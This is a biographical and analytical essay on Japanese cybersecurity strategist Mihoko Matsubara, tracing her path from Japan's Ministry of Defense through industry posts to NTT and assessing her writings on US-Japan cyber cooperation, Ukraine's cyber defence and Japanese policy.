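# Mihoko Matsubara: a career from Japan's Ministry of Defense to chief cybersecurity strategist at NTT

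## From the Ministry of Defense to cybersecurity research

Mihoko Matsubara (松原実穂子) is a Japanese specialist in cybersecurity policy, which concerns what governments and companies should do about attacks on computer networks. She is chief cybersecurity strategist at NTT in Tokyo and has written three books, according to *Mihoko Matsubara, International Fellow*, a profile from the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank. She still held the post in July 2026, according to Cyber Magazine's *Mihoko Matsubara* (2026). She began her career in the Japanese government, then earned a master's degree in Washington and worked at Hitachi Systems, Intel and Palo Alto Networks before joining NTT.

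NTT, short for Nippon Telegraph and Telephone, was once Japan's state telephone monopoly and is now a global telecommunications group. It appears as NTT Corporation in Matsubara's older biographies and as NTT, Inc. in those from 2025 on. The Ministry of Defense, her first employer on record, is the civilian ministry that runs the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's armed forces in all but name. It was called the Japan Defense Agency until January 2007.

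Most public information about Matsubara's early career comes from short biographies that institutions published with her articles and talks, and from one essay she wrote. She presumably supplied much of the text of those biographies, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that they are accurate.

### Waseda and the ministry

Matsubara joined the ministry after graduating from Waseda University, a private university in Tokyo, according to the author note for her contribution to *日常化するサイバー攻撃、問われる官民の責務* (2021), a booklet on cyberattacks from the Japanese policy institute NIRA. The note does not give her subject or year of graduation. Her English-language biographies usually start with the ministry and omit Waseda.

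In an essay for the blog of Fulbright, the US government's exchange programme, Matsubara says she spent nine years at the ministry. *Innovate or Enervate* (2013), a Pacific Forum CSIS collection of papers on the US-Japan alliance, gives the dates as 2001 to 2009 in its author notes. That is eight years by subtraction but nine if both the first and last calendar years count, which probably explains the difference. Nine full years would mean she joined in about 2000, a date none of the biographies give. Either way, she must have joined what was still the Japan Defense Agency, which became a ministry after most of her service.

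Little is public about what Matsubara did at the Ministry of Defense. The only job title on record, foreign liaison officer, comes from a single podcast interview. Cybellum's page for the episode, *Mihoko Matsubara*, describes her as having "started out" in that role in the Japanese government. Help Net Security's August 2023 article on the episode, *Cybersecurity as a global, multi-sector activity with Mihoko Matsubara*, applies the title to all nine years. Japanese civil servants usually change posts every few years, so Cybellum's more modest wording is safer.

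Even so, the title does not identify her area of work. The Ministry of Defense's recruitment brochure for career officials, *防衛省総合職入省案内2026*, sorts their work under headings that include defence policy, emergency response, information gathering and analysis, force build-up, and equipment. Someone who deals with foreign governments could work in almost any of these areas. Her bureau, rank and duties are not on the public record.

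The evidence of whom she dealt with is better. A 2014 biography for Cyber Dialogue, a conference in Canada, lists three letters of appreciation from the US government for her ministry work. Pacific Forum CSIS printed a longer list a year earlier, which also includes three letters, along with 11 commendation coins from the American side and one commendation from her own ministry. Such coins are medallions that American commanders and officials give as thanks, often quite informally. They suggest frequent contact with Americans, which fits a liaison job, but they are not evidence of seniority.

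None of this has any visible connection with cybersecurity. By her own account the subject came later, and partly by chance.

### Washington and the first article

Matsubara left the ministry in 2009 and entered Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington on a Fulbright award, earning a master's in international relations and economics. In her Fulbright essay, she writes that she had always been interested in international security, wanted to study it in a second language and from another point of view, and chose Washington because the security experts were there. She also aimed to publish at least one article in English before she graduated.

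Matsubara began writing about cybersecurity in English through a classmate who edited a policy journal. The subject was beginning to attract attention in the United States, and the editor asked Matsubara whether she knew anyone who could write about cybersecurity in Asia. Matsubara said she could do it herself. The editor helped her publish her first English piece on the subject, a blog post, and Matsubara describes the episode as "a turning point in my career".

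Neither the journal nor the title of the post appears in the essay. *Foreign Policy Digest*, one of the outlets Pacific Forum CSIS listed for her in 2013, would fit the description, but so would one or two others on the list.

She wrote the essay almost seven years after leaving SAIS, and the story may have become neater in the meantime, but its substance is easy to believe. Her biographies mention no technical training. She could offer an American editor a willingness to say yes, a background in defence, and the ability to read Japanese sources.

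Matsubara continued to use Japanese sources in her next post. Most Japanese news reports on cybersecurity are never translated into English, so she began writing English summaries and sharing them with colleagues. Help Net Security describes these translations as the start of her public work and says that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* picked up her articles. It gives no titles or dates, and its write-up is the only source for that claim.

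### The fellowships at Pacific Forum

After graduation, Matsubara had one more year in the United States on her Fulbright visa for academic training. She spent it on two fellowships at Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy research institute in Honolulu, where she studied cybersecurity cooperation between Japan and the United States. The institute was then affiliated with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and included "CSIS" in its name.

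Matsubara's own essay dates her Fulbright fellowship at SAIS from 2009 to 2011, which covers her degree. The Cyber Dialogue biography describes her as a Fulbright Scholar "between 2009 and 2012", very likely because it includes the extra year of training that followed under the same visa.

Sources disagree on how many fellowships she held. Pacific Forum CSIS lists one, a resident fellowship for 2011–2012 funded by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo, and the Henry Jackson Society's *Mihoko Matsubara* also lists one. Her own essay mentions two, and she is most likely to know. Pacific Forum had set up the Sasakawa programme in 2010 to train younger specialists on the alliance, and it steered them towards topics outside traditional military cooperation, such as space, biosecurity and energy. Cybersecurity was an obvious candidate because Tokyo and Washington had announced that they would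 cooperate on it only in June 2011, around the time she finished at SAIS.

### What she argued

Her main paper from this period, "A Long and Winding Road for Cybersecurity Cooperation Between Japan and the United States", came out in *Harvard Asia Quarterly* in 2012 and again in *Innovate or Enervate* in 2013. Going by its footnotes, she did much of the research in December 2011 and January 2012.

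Matsubara doubted that a broad multilateral arrangement for sharing information about cyberattacks was feasible. A government that tells another how an attack worked also reveals where its own systems are weak, and countries with different security interests hesitate to do that. They also disagree about privacy and regulation. She thought allies should share first because they already trust one another with intelligence. She believed Japan and the United States had the most reason to do so, since both had advanced technology and sensitive information to lose.

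Her account of the threat is weaker than her account of the institutions. She repeats an estimate that one wave of attacks on critical infrastructure (power, oil, gas, water) could do over $700 billion of damage, as much as fifty major hurricanes, and her source is an article in the trade publication *Washington Technology*. She also writes that power plants are vulnerable "to" SCADA, but SCADA systems are the control systems that attackers target. These weaknesses suggest that she came to the subject from policy. Her recommendations don't depend on the damage estimate or the SCADA claim.

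Her boldest proposal was to rewrite the US-Japan security treaty to cover cyberspace and to agree on rules of engagement there. She gave fuller reasons in a 2013 article for *World Politics Review*, *Japan and the U.S. Need to Operationalize Cybersecurity Cooperation*. Article 5 of the treaty deals with an "armed attack" in territories under Japanese administration. International law has no settled definition of the use of force in cyberspace, and cyberspace has no clear borders, so neither ally could tell from the text what it was obliged to do for the other after a cyberattack. She noted that Australia and the United States had already revised their own treaty in September 2011.

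Vincent Manzo, a fellow at CSIS, took up the idea in his paper for *Innovate or Enervate*, citing her article and proposing that the revision also cover attacks on satellites. He was a colleague, with a fellowship from the same Sasakawa programme, but he was also a specialist in deterrence.

She also argued that the Japanese government should reconsider whether the Self-Defense Forces should have offensive cyber capabilities, which meant confronting constitutional limits. She said it should also amend the law governing the forces to make cyberspace one of their areas of responsibility.

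*Moving Forward with US-Japan Cybersecurity Cooperation* (2012), a two-page commentary Matsubara wrote for Pacific Forum, focuses largely on secrecy. She argues that a useful warning identifies the targets of an attack and the weak points in a network, so the United States will share it only with a partner that can keep it secret. Japan had no anti-espionage law and its ministries had no common system of security clearances, which gave Washington reason to withhold such warnings. The cabinet's cybersecurity centre, NISC, could not make ministries or companies report attacks or carry out its recommendations. Companies kept quiet about their weaknesses because they feared harming their reputations and helping competitors.

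Some of the detail seems to draw on inside knowledge of the ministry, although she does not mention her service there. She wrote that the US Air Force had begun to train for operations with degraded communications. Japanese forces needed the same training and ought to do it jointly with the Americans, she argued, but their rules on protecting information were too weak for the United States to share the sensitive lessons. She also noted that prosecuting someone for leaking secrets could reveal those secrets in court, because the constitution requires open trials and the Self-Defense Forces have no military court.

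Matsubara argued for stricter secrecy when the politics were against it. Yoshihiko Noda's government had promised a secrecy bill for 2012 but abandoned it that March, citing a crowded agenda and expecting strong resistance. Journalists, lawyers and opposition parties, with prewar censorship in mind, feared that officials would classify whatever they liked. Matsubara reports their case fairly but doesn't answer it. Her commentary doesn't propose that a court, a parliamentary committee or anyone else review what the government classifies, and without such a proposal she was unlikely to persuade the people who had blocked the bill.

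By 2013 she had extended her argument for security clearances to private companies. They had much of the relevant expertise, but the government could not show them classified warnings unless their staff had clearances too. She also asked the American and Japanese governments to align their lists of critical infrastructure, since the United States counted 18 sectors and Japan only 10. Because supply chains cross borders, each country needed to know which parts of them the other considered vital.

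She extended the same programme to a third country in the cybersecurity chapter of "Beyond the Pacific", a joint paper on US-Japan-UK cooperation in *Innovate or Enervate*. Its proposals include named contact points in each government, a secure channel between them, a watch list for cyber-espionage with a yearly review, and a common system for checking supply chains. Her example is the F-35 fighter, which all three countries planned to buy and whose design data had allegedly leaked to China's military. A theft from one buyer damages the other two. On the use of force, she cites a September 2012 speech by Harold Koh, the US State Department's legal adviser, who said that cyber operations causing death, injury or "significant destruction" would likely count as a use of force. Matsubara asks the three governments to decide how much destruction is significant, but does not suggest a threshold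 herself.

According to Pacific Forum CSIS, by March 2013 Matsubara had also discussed cybersecurity at symposiums in six Japanese cities at the invitation of the US Embassy in Tokyo, and had lectured to 60 senior journalists at the Japan National Press Club.

Her publications also helped her towards a job, though not quickly. A fellow SAIS graduate who had joined a cybersecurity firm introduced her to colleagues there who researched Asia, and she recalls in the Fulbright essay that the publications served as proof of her interest. She still had no job lined up as her second fellowship ran out, and she admits she was "quite scared". The wait cannot have been long, because when Pacific Forum published her commentary on 28 June 2012, she signed it as a cybersecurity analyst at Hitachi Systems and a non-resident fellow of the institute, a tie she kept for some years.

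## Company posts at Hitachi Systems, Intel and Palo Alto Networks

Matsubara worked for three technology companies between 2012 and her move to NTT. Her biographies list them in the same order but give almost no dates, so the best evidence of when she changed jobs is the affiliation she gave in her articles.

### Hitachi Systems

Matsubara was working at Hitachi Systems, an IT services company in the Hitachi group, by June 2012. She was still there in 2014, when Cyber Dialogue described her as a cybersecurity analyst in Tokyo who focused on geopolitical threats and policy. Such analysts usually study who has reason to attack and how governments are responding, while engineers analyze the malicious software. Anything she wrote for the company or its customers is not public.

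Apart from the June 2012 commentary, her published articles from these years rarely mention her employer. In *World Politics Review* in 2013, she was identified only as "a cybersecurity analyst" with a Pacific Forum fellowship. *Japan's New Cybersecurity Mission* (Matsubara, 2013), an article for the magazine *The Diplomat*, described her in much the same way. A biography from about 2014 at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, omits the job altogether. Presumably this kept her opinions on treaties and military law separate from the company's.

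The omission matters in the *World Politics Review* article, where Matsubara asked Washington to support a new body that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) was setting up to certify the cybersecurity of infrastructure for export. At the time, Japan had to rely on European or American institutes for such certificates. The Hitachi group sells power and railway equipment abroad, so readers might have wanted to know that she worked for it.

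Her *Diplomat* article proposed three initiatives for the Japanese government, including a change in the law that she thought would help the country's cybersecurity industry. She advised the government to explain its intention carefully, because others might take the change as encouragement to abuse intellectual property or reject foreign security products.

In February 2014 the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published her *Countering Cyber-Espionage and Sabotage*. She argued that Japan and Britain had revived their cooperation and now had to make it operational, to the benefit of both. She had also used the word "operational" about Japan and the United States a year earlier, to mean replacing a vague agenda with specific commitments on sharing information and protecting infrastructure.

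She had already proposed such commitments for Britain in "Beyond the Pacific". Unlike the United States, Britain had no mutual defence treaty with Japan, so there was none to revise. Cooperation had to rest on what each side gained from it, which may be why she stressed mutual benefit.

### The 2015 conference in Estonia

According to the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, Matsubara was the first Japanese speaker at NATO's International Conference on Cyber Conflict (CyCon), in Estonia in 2015. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence holds CyCon every year in Tallinn. The centre's advance notice, *Ilves, Rogers, Ducaru Among CyCon Speakers*, gives the dates as 26 to 29 May and the theme as "Architectures in Cyberspace". It names the Estonian president, the head of US Cyber Command and a NATO assistant secretary general as speakers. It mentions the many academic and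 industry speakers only as a group, so the absence of Matsubara's name is not evidence against the think tank's claim.

Her biography is the only source for the claim that she was the first Japanese speaker at the conference. It is easy to believe that she spoke there, but confirming that she was the first would require checking the programmes of the previous six conferences.

Her employer at the time of the conference is also uncertain. She was at Hitachi Systems in 2014 and at Intel by the autumn of 2015 or soon after, and the conference took place between those dates.

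### Intel

Matsubara was cybersecurity policy director at Intel K.K., the Japanese subsidiary of the American chipmaker. She joined no earlier than 2014 and had left by May 2016. The Henry Jackson Society and the RSA Conference, a security industry event, both list the post, but shorter biographies often omit it. Her biography at Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, names none of her three company employers, though it mentions her membership of a Japanese government research committee from 2014 to 2018.

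No source describes her duties at Intel. A policy director at a technology company normally follows legislation and argues the company's case to officials. The one article she is known to have signed with her Intel title, a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations called *Japan's New Cybersecurity Strategy*, fits that description. It assessed the three-year strategy that the Japanese cabinet had approved in September 2015.

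Some of her earlier complaints applied less by then. In 2012 she had written that NISC could not make ministries carry out its recommendations. A 2014 law made NISC formally responsible for national strategy and for the security of ministries, and the government now planned to let NISC audit affiliated bodies as well, including the Japan Pension Service, which had suffered a large theft of personal data in May 2015. She thought outside auditors would improve security there. She also wanted companies to explain to the public how the new My Number identification system protected personal data, because people who distrusted the system would not use it.

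She was more lenient about the internet of things, the everyday and industrial devices with network connections. The strategy presented these devices as a business opportunity and set no milestones for securing them. Matsubara noted the gap but thought government regulation or guidance "would be somewhat premature" and wanted industry to work out an approach with the government. Intel sold chips for such devices and had an obvious interest in light regulation, though she disclosed at the top of the post that she worked there. Her emphasis had changed since 2012, when she counted NISC's inability to compel companies to report attacks as a weakness.

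### Chief security officer for Japan

By 13 May 2016 Matsubara was writing for Palo Alto Networks, an American company that sells firewalls and other security products. Her first title there was chief security officer for Japan.

In most companies, a person with that title protects the company itself. *Japan's Cybersecurity Guidelines for Business Leadership* (2016), the first article she wrote at Palo Alto Networks with her colleague Danielle Kriz, lists what METI expected Japanese executives to require of their security chiefs. The chiefs were to write a security policy, build a team, identify which assets needed protection, secure a budget, and prepare and rehearse an emergency response.

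Nothing on record suggests that Matsubara did any of this for Palo Alto Networks. The company had a global CSO, Rick Howard, whom she named in her Palo Alto Networks report on a Tokyo conference (2016). Her recorded work consisted of writing, speaking and meeting people. On 21 June 2017, for example, she spoke in Japanese, with an interpreter, to an audience of 36 at a Foreign Press Center Japan (FPCJ) briefing on the security of the 2020 Tokyo Olympics. According to FPCJ's *Video Report* (2017), the audience included five foreign journalists, from Brazil, China, France, Germany and the United States.

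Such a post helps a vendor because officials and executives who would not sit through a sales pitch may listen to an adviser with a background in government. The title may have helped too, although it was unfamiliar in Japan. In another article, *The Safe Zone and Other Challenges to Japan's Cybersecurity Governance Efforts* (2016), Matsubara and Kriz wrote that Japanese companies were a few years behind in appointing security chiefs, and that "C-level" posts such as chief executive carry no legal responsibility under Japan's Companies Act. Four months earlier, they had written that the same act requires C-level officers to ensure internal controls, including information security. They seem to have corrected themselves without saying so.

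### The company articles

Matsubara wrote at least 18 articles for the company's blog between May 2016 and December 2017, including five in December 2016. She wrote the series with Kriz to explain Japan's cybersecurity efforts to foreign governments and companies. She had done similar work in her English summaries of Japanese news, but now her publisher was a security vendor that stood to gain if readers spent more on security.

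Kriz and Matsubara (2016), in *Big News for Small Businesses in Japan*, took up new NISC guidance for business managers. Firms that Japan classes as small or medium-sized, generally those with fewer than 300 employees, make up 99.7 per cent of its companies and employ about 70 per cent of its workers. They also supply parts to the large manufacturers. As large companies improved their defences, attackers turned to these smaller firms, where the owner or a relative often looked after the computers. The article's main evidence is a government agency's survey of nearly 4,000 representatives of such firms in November 2015:

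| Share of firms with | Fewer than 5 employees | Fewer than 100 | 101–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security product or service | 25% | 15% | 8% |
| No one to consult about security | 72% | 38% | 30% |
| No security training for staff | 81% | 52% | 40% |

Most firms, even among the smallest, had bought some protection but lacked advice and training. NISC's working group proposed local consultation desks and seminars, which address that gap directly, along with cloud-based security services and cyber insurance. Kriz and Matsubara endorsed the effort but warned that money would be the main obstacle and that the government had not made clear whether it would pay for any of it. They suggested that automated cloud services might cut costs for the larger of these firms. Palo Alto Networks sold such services. The table supports the consultation desks more strongly than it supports automated cloud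 services.

In Palo Alto Networks' *How Japan Is Aiming to Close the Cybersecurity Skills Gap* (2017), Matsubara cited METI's estimate that Japan was short of about 132,000 IT professionals and would be short of about 193,000 by 2020, when Tokyo was due to host the Olympics. She attributed the shortage to Japanese companies treating IT as a way to save money and leaving it to contractors. Only 24.8 per cent of the country's IT engineers worked in-house, against 71.5 per cent in the United States. A company without its own engineers has few people who can explain a cyber risk to its managers, and 34 per cent of Japanese executives did not regard cybersecurity as a business matter.

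She wanted executives to take the lead and bring some of the work back in-house. The government's role was training, and two new centres had opened in April 2017. METI's centre would take up to 100 people a year. Its year-long course for mid-career staff covered industrial control systems and how to brief a board in financial terms. The communications ministry's centre would train 40 people under 25 each year. It would also run exercises for 3,000 officials and infrastructure staff, up from 1,500 participants the year before and 200 the year before that.

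Matsubara called the centres "a positive step forward" but cautioned that employers would have to wait at least a year for results. She did not compare the centres' capacity with the shortage. With 140 trainees a year and some short exercises, they could not come close to ending it before the Olympics, so the case for them depends on graduates changing how their employers work.

Two further articles dealt with Japan's work abroad. *Japan's Cybersecurity Capacity-Building Support for ASEAN* (Palo Alto Networks, 2017) began with the uneven defences among members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, Japan's second-largest trading partner. An attack on one country can do damage in another, so Japan had its own reasons to help. Matsubara traced that help from 2009, when the talks were about how to write a security policy, to a later stage when members wanted to improve their national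 emergency response teams. She also reported that one aim of Japan's 2016 aid policy was to create opportunities for the Japanese technology industry.

The article documents meetings and courses thoroughly but offers no evidence that any of them made a network safer. She recommended that Japan share what it had learned from its guidelines for executives and from METI's training centre, so that business leaders in Southeast Asia would take charge of protecting infrastructure. This recommendation was early, since the centre was three months old and its course for executives had not yet begun.

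Palo Alto Networks' *Highlighting Japan-India Cybersecurity Cooperation in the “Confluence of the Two Seas”* (2017) contains her most specific request on behalf of industry. She recommended inviting company representatives to the official cyber talks between Japan and India, since companies run most infrastructure and hold much of the information about attacks. The two countries had held these talks in November 2012 and August 2017. She took the larger delegations of 2017 as a sign of progress but did not address the gap of almost five years between the meetings, which suggests a lack of it.

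Her evidence on information sharing came from the company's own Asia-Pacific survey, in which 83 per cent of respondents thought sharing threat intelligence with the authorities was important, while 44 per cent shared it with others in their industry. Comparing the two figures shows little, because the first measures opinion about sharing with governments and the second measures actual sharing among companies. She had also reported a better explanation from Howard, who said at the Tokyo conference in 2016 that sharing had worked badly because security vendors make money from their information and compete on it. Taking part in government talks would not change that, and she doesn't mention this explanation in the India article.

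### Asia-Pacific

Matsubara's second post at Palo Alto Networks was vice president and public sector chief security officer for Asia-Pacific. She held it in Singapore, according to the author note in a commentary she wrote for a research school there (Matsubara, 2020). Palo Alto Networks still called her "CSO Japan" on 25 September 2017, so the promotion probably came after that. She began writing about a wider range of subjects at about the same time. In October she wrote about Singapore's annual cybersecurity week, and the latest article on her Palo Alto Networks author page, from 13 December 2017, is about women in cybersecurity across the region.

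In December 2016 Palo Alto Networks launched a cybersecurity guide for Japanese executives with a press conference and a party in Tokyo. Matsubara wrote about the launch for the company (Palo Alto Networks, 2016). Shinichi Yokohama, then head of cyber security integration at NTT, her next employer, was one of the guide's authors. No source connects the guide with her later job, but she and Yokohama had good reason to know each other.

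## The post at NTT and the three books

None of Matsubara's public biographies gives the date she joined NTT. Her last known article for Palo Alto Networks came out on 13 December 2017, and by 2019 she was writing as NTT's chief cybersecurity strategist, so she probably moved in 2018.

### What the strategist does

Matsubara's biographies describe a public-facing job, although the title of chief cybersecurity strategist suggests someone who plans a company's defences. According to the RSA Conference, she is responsible for "public advocacy", which means publishing and speaking about the cybersecurity efforts of NTT and Japan to build contacts with academics, officials and other companies. More recent biographies mostly shorten this to "thought leadership". New America, a think tank in Washington, adds that she shares "Japanese or industry's perspectives", meaning that she also speaks on behalf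 of industry.

In Food Digital's *NTT Q&A*, a trade magazine interview, Matsubara says that many people worry about cyberattacks without knowing the technical side. She describes her job as explaining the threats and countermeasures to them without jargon, using statistics and examples from their own region or sector.

Other people at NTT look after its networks. In December 2024 NTT published predictions by five of its specialists, including a counselor to the group's global chief information security officer (CISO), the CISO of its security subsidiary, and Matsubara. A CISO is the executive responsible for protecting a company's systems. There is no record of Matsubara having that duty at NTT or at Palo Alto Networks.

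Matsubara (2019) wrote an early article, *NTT's cybersecurity journey empowered by diversity*, for *Australian Cyber Security Magazine*. In it, she said that NTT was now willing to share what it had learned and wanted partners abroad. The group had more than 960 subsidiaries and 280,000 employees, and she wrote that its combined IT services would make it one of the world's top five IT companies.

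She also admitted that NTT's size was a problem. The subsidiaries differed in business and scale, some were better protected than others, and constant mergers made it harder for them to communicate. NTT had therefore redefined its security strategy for the whole group in 2018. It also needed a common vocabulary for cybersecurity and a way for specialists in different subsidiaries to meet and work together.

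Such an article is useful, but it should be read as a company's description of itself. Matsubara writes as an employee of a group that sells security services, data centres and mobile networks, and she had every reason to present its reorganisation well. She also says the subsidiaries operate in more than 190 countries, which looks high, since NTT's own 2024 release gives operations in over 80 countries and clients in over 190.

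### The first book

Shinchosha, a large Tokyo publisher, published Matsubara's first book in 2019. Her English-language biographies describe its contents but don't give its title. According to Lawfare, it covers attackers, defenders and cyber threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking, how and why, collected so that potential victims can prepare. She wrote it for business leaders, according to *Ms Mihoko Matsubara*, a speaker profile from Singapore International Cyber Week.

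She had been trying to reach those readers since her time at Palo Alto Networks. In the Food Digital interview, she advises them mainly on organisation. A security chief needs allies among the top executives and on the board, and clear lines of communication to middle managers. After a breach, the company should look for the communication failures that allowed it as well as the technical gaps, and its leaders should give the security team the means to close them.

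The book won a prize from the Okawa Foundation for Information and Telecommunications, but sources give different years. The National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute, gives 2020. The author note to her later chapter *Japan's Cybersecurity Policies* gives the Japanese fiscal year 2020, which ran from April 2020 to March 2021. Pacific Forum's biography gives fiscal 2021, but it doesn't mention her second book and is probably the oldest of the three sources, so 2020 is more likely to be right. The foundation may have presented the fiscal 2020 prize in early 2021, which would explain the discrepancy.

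According to the Henry Jackson Society, Matsubara has also written a weekly cybersecurity column for Keizai Premium, the digital business edition of the *Mainichi Shimbun*, a Japanese national daily.

### Ukraine's cyber war

Her second book, *ウクライナのサイバー戦争* ("Ukraine's Cyber War"), appeared in Shinchosha's paperback series in August 2023 and won an award from the Digital Policy Forum in 2024. It tries to explain why Ukraine held out against Russian cyberattacks from 2022 after Russia had beaten it thoroughly in 2014.

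The journalist Yoshiko Sakurai (2023) summarised the argument in a column, *サイバー弱者日本、ウクライナに学べ* ("Japan, Weak in Cyber, Should Learn from Ukraine"). According to Sakurai, Matsubara argues that Ukraine worked desperately hard to help itself and had American support. The column ran in *Shukan Shincho*, a weekly from the book's publisher, so its praise is not quite independent.

Ukraine's own effort included spreading its communications across many companies. By December 2021 it had more than 4,900 internet service providers, too many for Russia to destroy at once with missiles or malware. The protection was probably somewhat weaker than that number suggests, since small providers often share cables and power supplies.

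American help began well before the invasion. Ukraine first received a US military cyber team in 2018, and in December 2021 it invited a "hunt forward" mission, in which American specialists search a partner's networks for intruders. With 39 people, it was the largest such deployment up to then. In mid-January 2022 Russia launched a wave of wiper attacks, which erase victims' data to stop them from operating. The networks that the Americans had checked and strengthened suffered no damage. That is encouraging, but it is hard to say how much the mission achieved without knowing whether the attackers tried to enter those networks.

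The best example in Sakurai's summary is the rescue of the Ukrainian government's data. On 13 and 14 January 2022, attackers hit the websites of more than 70 Ukrainian government bodies and completely defaced 22 of them. The government feared losing the records it depended on and decided to move them to the cloud. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offered to help. On the morning of 26 February, two days after the invasion began, the data went onto suitcase-sized storage devices and from there to the cloud. It included civil and land registers, tax and bank records, and data from 27 ministries and agencies, 18 universities and the country's largest bank.

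Russia destroyed a Ukrainian government data centre within a week of the invasion. Ukraine later thanked AWS for saving its government and economy. It did so at an AWS event, where praise was to be expected, but the speed with which Russia destroyed the data centre is reason enough to keep a copy of the data abroad.

Sakurai draws a harsher conclusion than she credits to Matsubara. She argues that Japan must either open most of its information to the United States or give way to Chinese and Russian attacks. Her immediate concern was a *Washington Post* report, published the same month as the book, that Chinese military hackers had penetrated Japan's defence networks and that Tokyo had declined an American hunt forward team. Ukraine's experience supports accepting such help, but it doesn't show that a country must give up control of most of its information to get it.

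### How Ukrainian companies kept working

According to SICW, Matsubara's third book, published in September 2025, is about Ukrainian companies that run critical infrastructure and what others can learn from their resilience. The subject suits an author at a telecommunications group, since companies run most of the networks and power plants an enemy would attack.

She explained the main lessons in an interview, SecurityWeek's *China's Cyber Silence Is More Worrying Than Russia's Noise*, apparently from late 2025. Ukraine had eight years between the annexation of Crimea and the full invasion, and suffered repeated attacks on its infrastructure in that time. In her view, it survived by doing familiar things well, including layered defences, good intelligence and constant "red teaming", in which friendly specialists attack a network to find its weak points. She says countries and companies should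 start now because money and people will be hard to find once a war begins.

This is sensible advice, though a company in a country at peace may reasonably ask how much to spend on it. Ukrainian companies had already been hit and knew who would attack them, while a Japanese power company has to justify the same spending to shareholders before anything has happened. Matsubara usually answers by pointing to attacks in Japan. In the Food Digital interview she names two "wake-up calls", both involving ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. The first, in February 2022, hit the supplier Kojima Press Industry and forced Toyota to suspend work at its Japanese factories. The second hit the Port of Nagoya in July 2023. Neither case involved a war, and both showed how far the damage can spread from one company.

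She also told SecurityWeek that open sources showed no destructive Chinese operation against "our critical infrastructure". Many people attribute this to fear of American retaliation. Matsubara, who said she had no proof, suspects that China has watched Russia reveal its methods with each disruptive attack, which teaches defenders something, and is saving its own for a surprise. Her theory fits her account of Ukraine, which got better at defending itself under repeated attack, but fear of retaliation would explain the absence of Chinese attacks just as well.

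Not all her colleagues expect the same restraint. In NTT's predictions for 2025, John Petrie, counselor to the global CISO, thought China might order disruptive operations against Western countries and Japan in response to American tariffs. Such differences are a good reason not to treat her opinions as NTT's.

### "Japan's Cybersecurity Policies"

The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, published Matsubara's chapter on Japanese policy in the volume *Japan in an Era of Geopolitics*. The chapter is a short history from 2000 to the summer of 2023, and most of the reforms it describes follow a shock or a deadline.

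In January 2000 attackers defaced the websites of several government agencies. By the end of February the cabinet had an office for information security, which became a national centre in 2005. In September 2011 the press reported attacks on three major defence contractors, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, IHI and Kawasaki Heavy Industries. Two years later Tokyo won the bid to host the 2020 Olympics, an obvious target, which gave the government a deadline for its defences. The basic law on cybersecurity followed in November 2014, and the government then reorganised the centre under that law as NISC.

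Matsubara presents the Games as a triumph. They faced 450 million cyberattacks, twice as many as the London Games of 2012, and none disrupted operations. The lack of disruption matters much more than the number of attacks. Such totals usually include automated probes that any protected network blocks, so they are a poor measure of how dangerous the attackers were. The chapter would have been better if it had mentioned that NTT supplied telecommunications for the Games.

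After the Games, the chapter covers economic security. A May 2022 law aimed to secure supplies of critical goods, access to essential services and the development of important technologies. Matsubara argues that none of these is possible without cybersecurity. An attack on one company can spread through its suppliers and customers until it becomes a national problem, as the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline did in the United States in 2021. At Nagoya, criminals stopped the loading and unloading of cargo for about two days and disrupted the car and clothing industries.

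She concludes from this that Japan needs closer cooperation between government and companies, as well as "active cyber defence", a policy the government had adopted in its National Security Strategy of December 2022. Under this policy, the authorities would act in advance against a serious cyberattack, even one too limited to count as an armed attack.

The argument is convincing on cooperation but incomplete on active defence, because ransomware gangs can rent new servers quickly and a government can disable an attacker's system only if it finds the system in time. The five-page chapter does not discuss how the government would find these systems, who would authorise an operation or what would happen if officials chose the wrong target.

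Japan's parliament passed the active cyber defence laws in May 2025. They allow the police and the Self-Defense Forces to enter and disable systems used in serious attacks. They also allow the government to analyse certain communications data for signs of an attack, and they require infrastructure operators to report incidents. An independent commission oversees the new powers. The National Cybersecurity Office replaced NISC the same year.

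In the Food Digital interview, Matsubara says the legislation is meant to limit the damage from attacks that threaten national security. She also welcomes the government's new power to give security clearances to employees of infrastructure companies and share classified warnings with them. The clearances come from a separate law that parliament passed in 2024 and that took effect in May 2025, not from a revision of the 2022 economic security law, as she says.

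Much of this, including the duty to report attacks and the clearances for company staff, is close to what she wanted more than a decade earlier. She doesn't claim credit for it, and told Food Digital that the war in Ukraine had pushed Japan to strengthen its defences, including in cyberspace, and that the pandemic and recent geopolitical tensions had led to the economic security law.

She also reported that Japan had the lowest ransomware infection rate among 15 major countries and that fewer of its victims paid. She cited three reasons from Yukimi Sohta of the security company Proofpoint: Japanese companies keep more backups because of natural disasters, their culture discourages paying criminals, and their cyber insurance does not cover ransoms.

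Her other policy chapter from her NTT years, "Japan's 5G Security Strategy and Competition in Emerging Technologies", appeared in December 2022 in *Toward a U.S.-Japan Technology Alliance*, a book from the Japan programme of CSIS. NTT is a mobile operator with a direct interest in 5G, but Matsubara said in the SecurityWeek interview that countries had adopted 5G services much more slowly than expected, because the technology was expensive and people were still looking for uses that would justify the cost.

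### AI in attack and defence

Matsubara's recent statements on AI begin with her contribution to NTT's predictions for 2025, in which she expected more ransomware, phishing (messages or websites that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Her best evidence was that police in China in November 2023 and in Japan in May 2024 had arrested people for making ransomware with generative AI, which can produce text and code. She also cited a security company's estimate that AI had written 40 per cent of the fraudulent business emails it detected. That estimate is less reliable because it is often hard to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a short email.

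Matsubara proposed that defenders use AI too. American security teams were spending $3.3 billion on sorting alerts by hand, according to Vectra AI, which sells software to automate the work. She recommended a central platform to bring the analysis together, but warned against relying too much on one supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had caused a worldwide IT outage. The two recommendations are in tension, and she had little room in a short prediction to say how a company should balance them.

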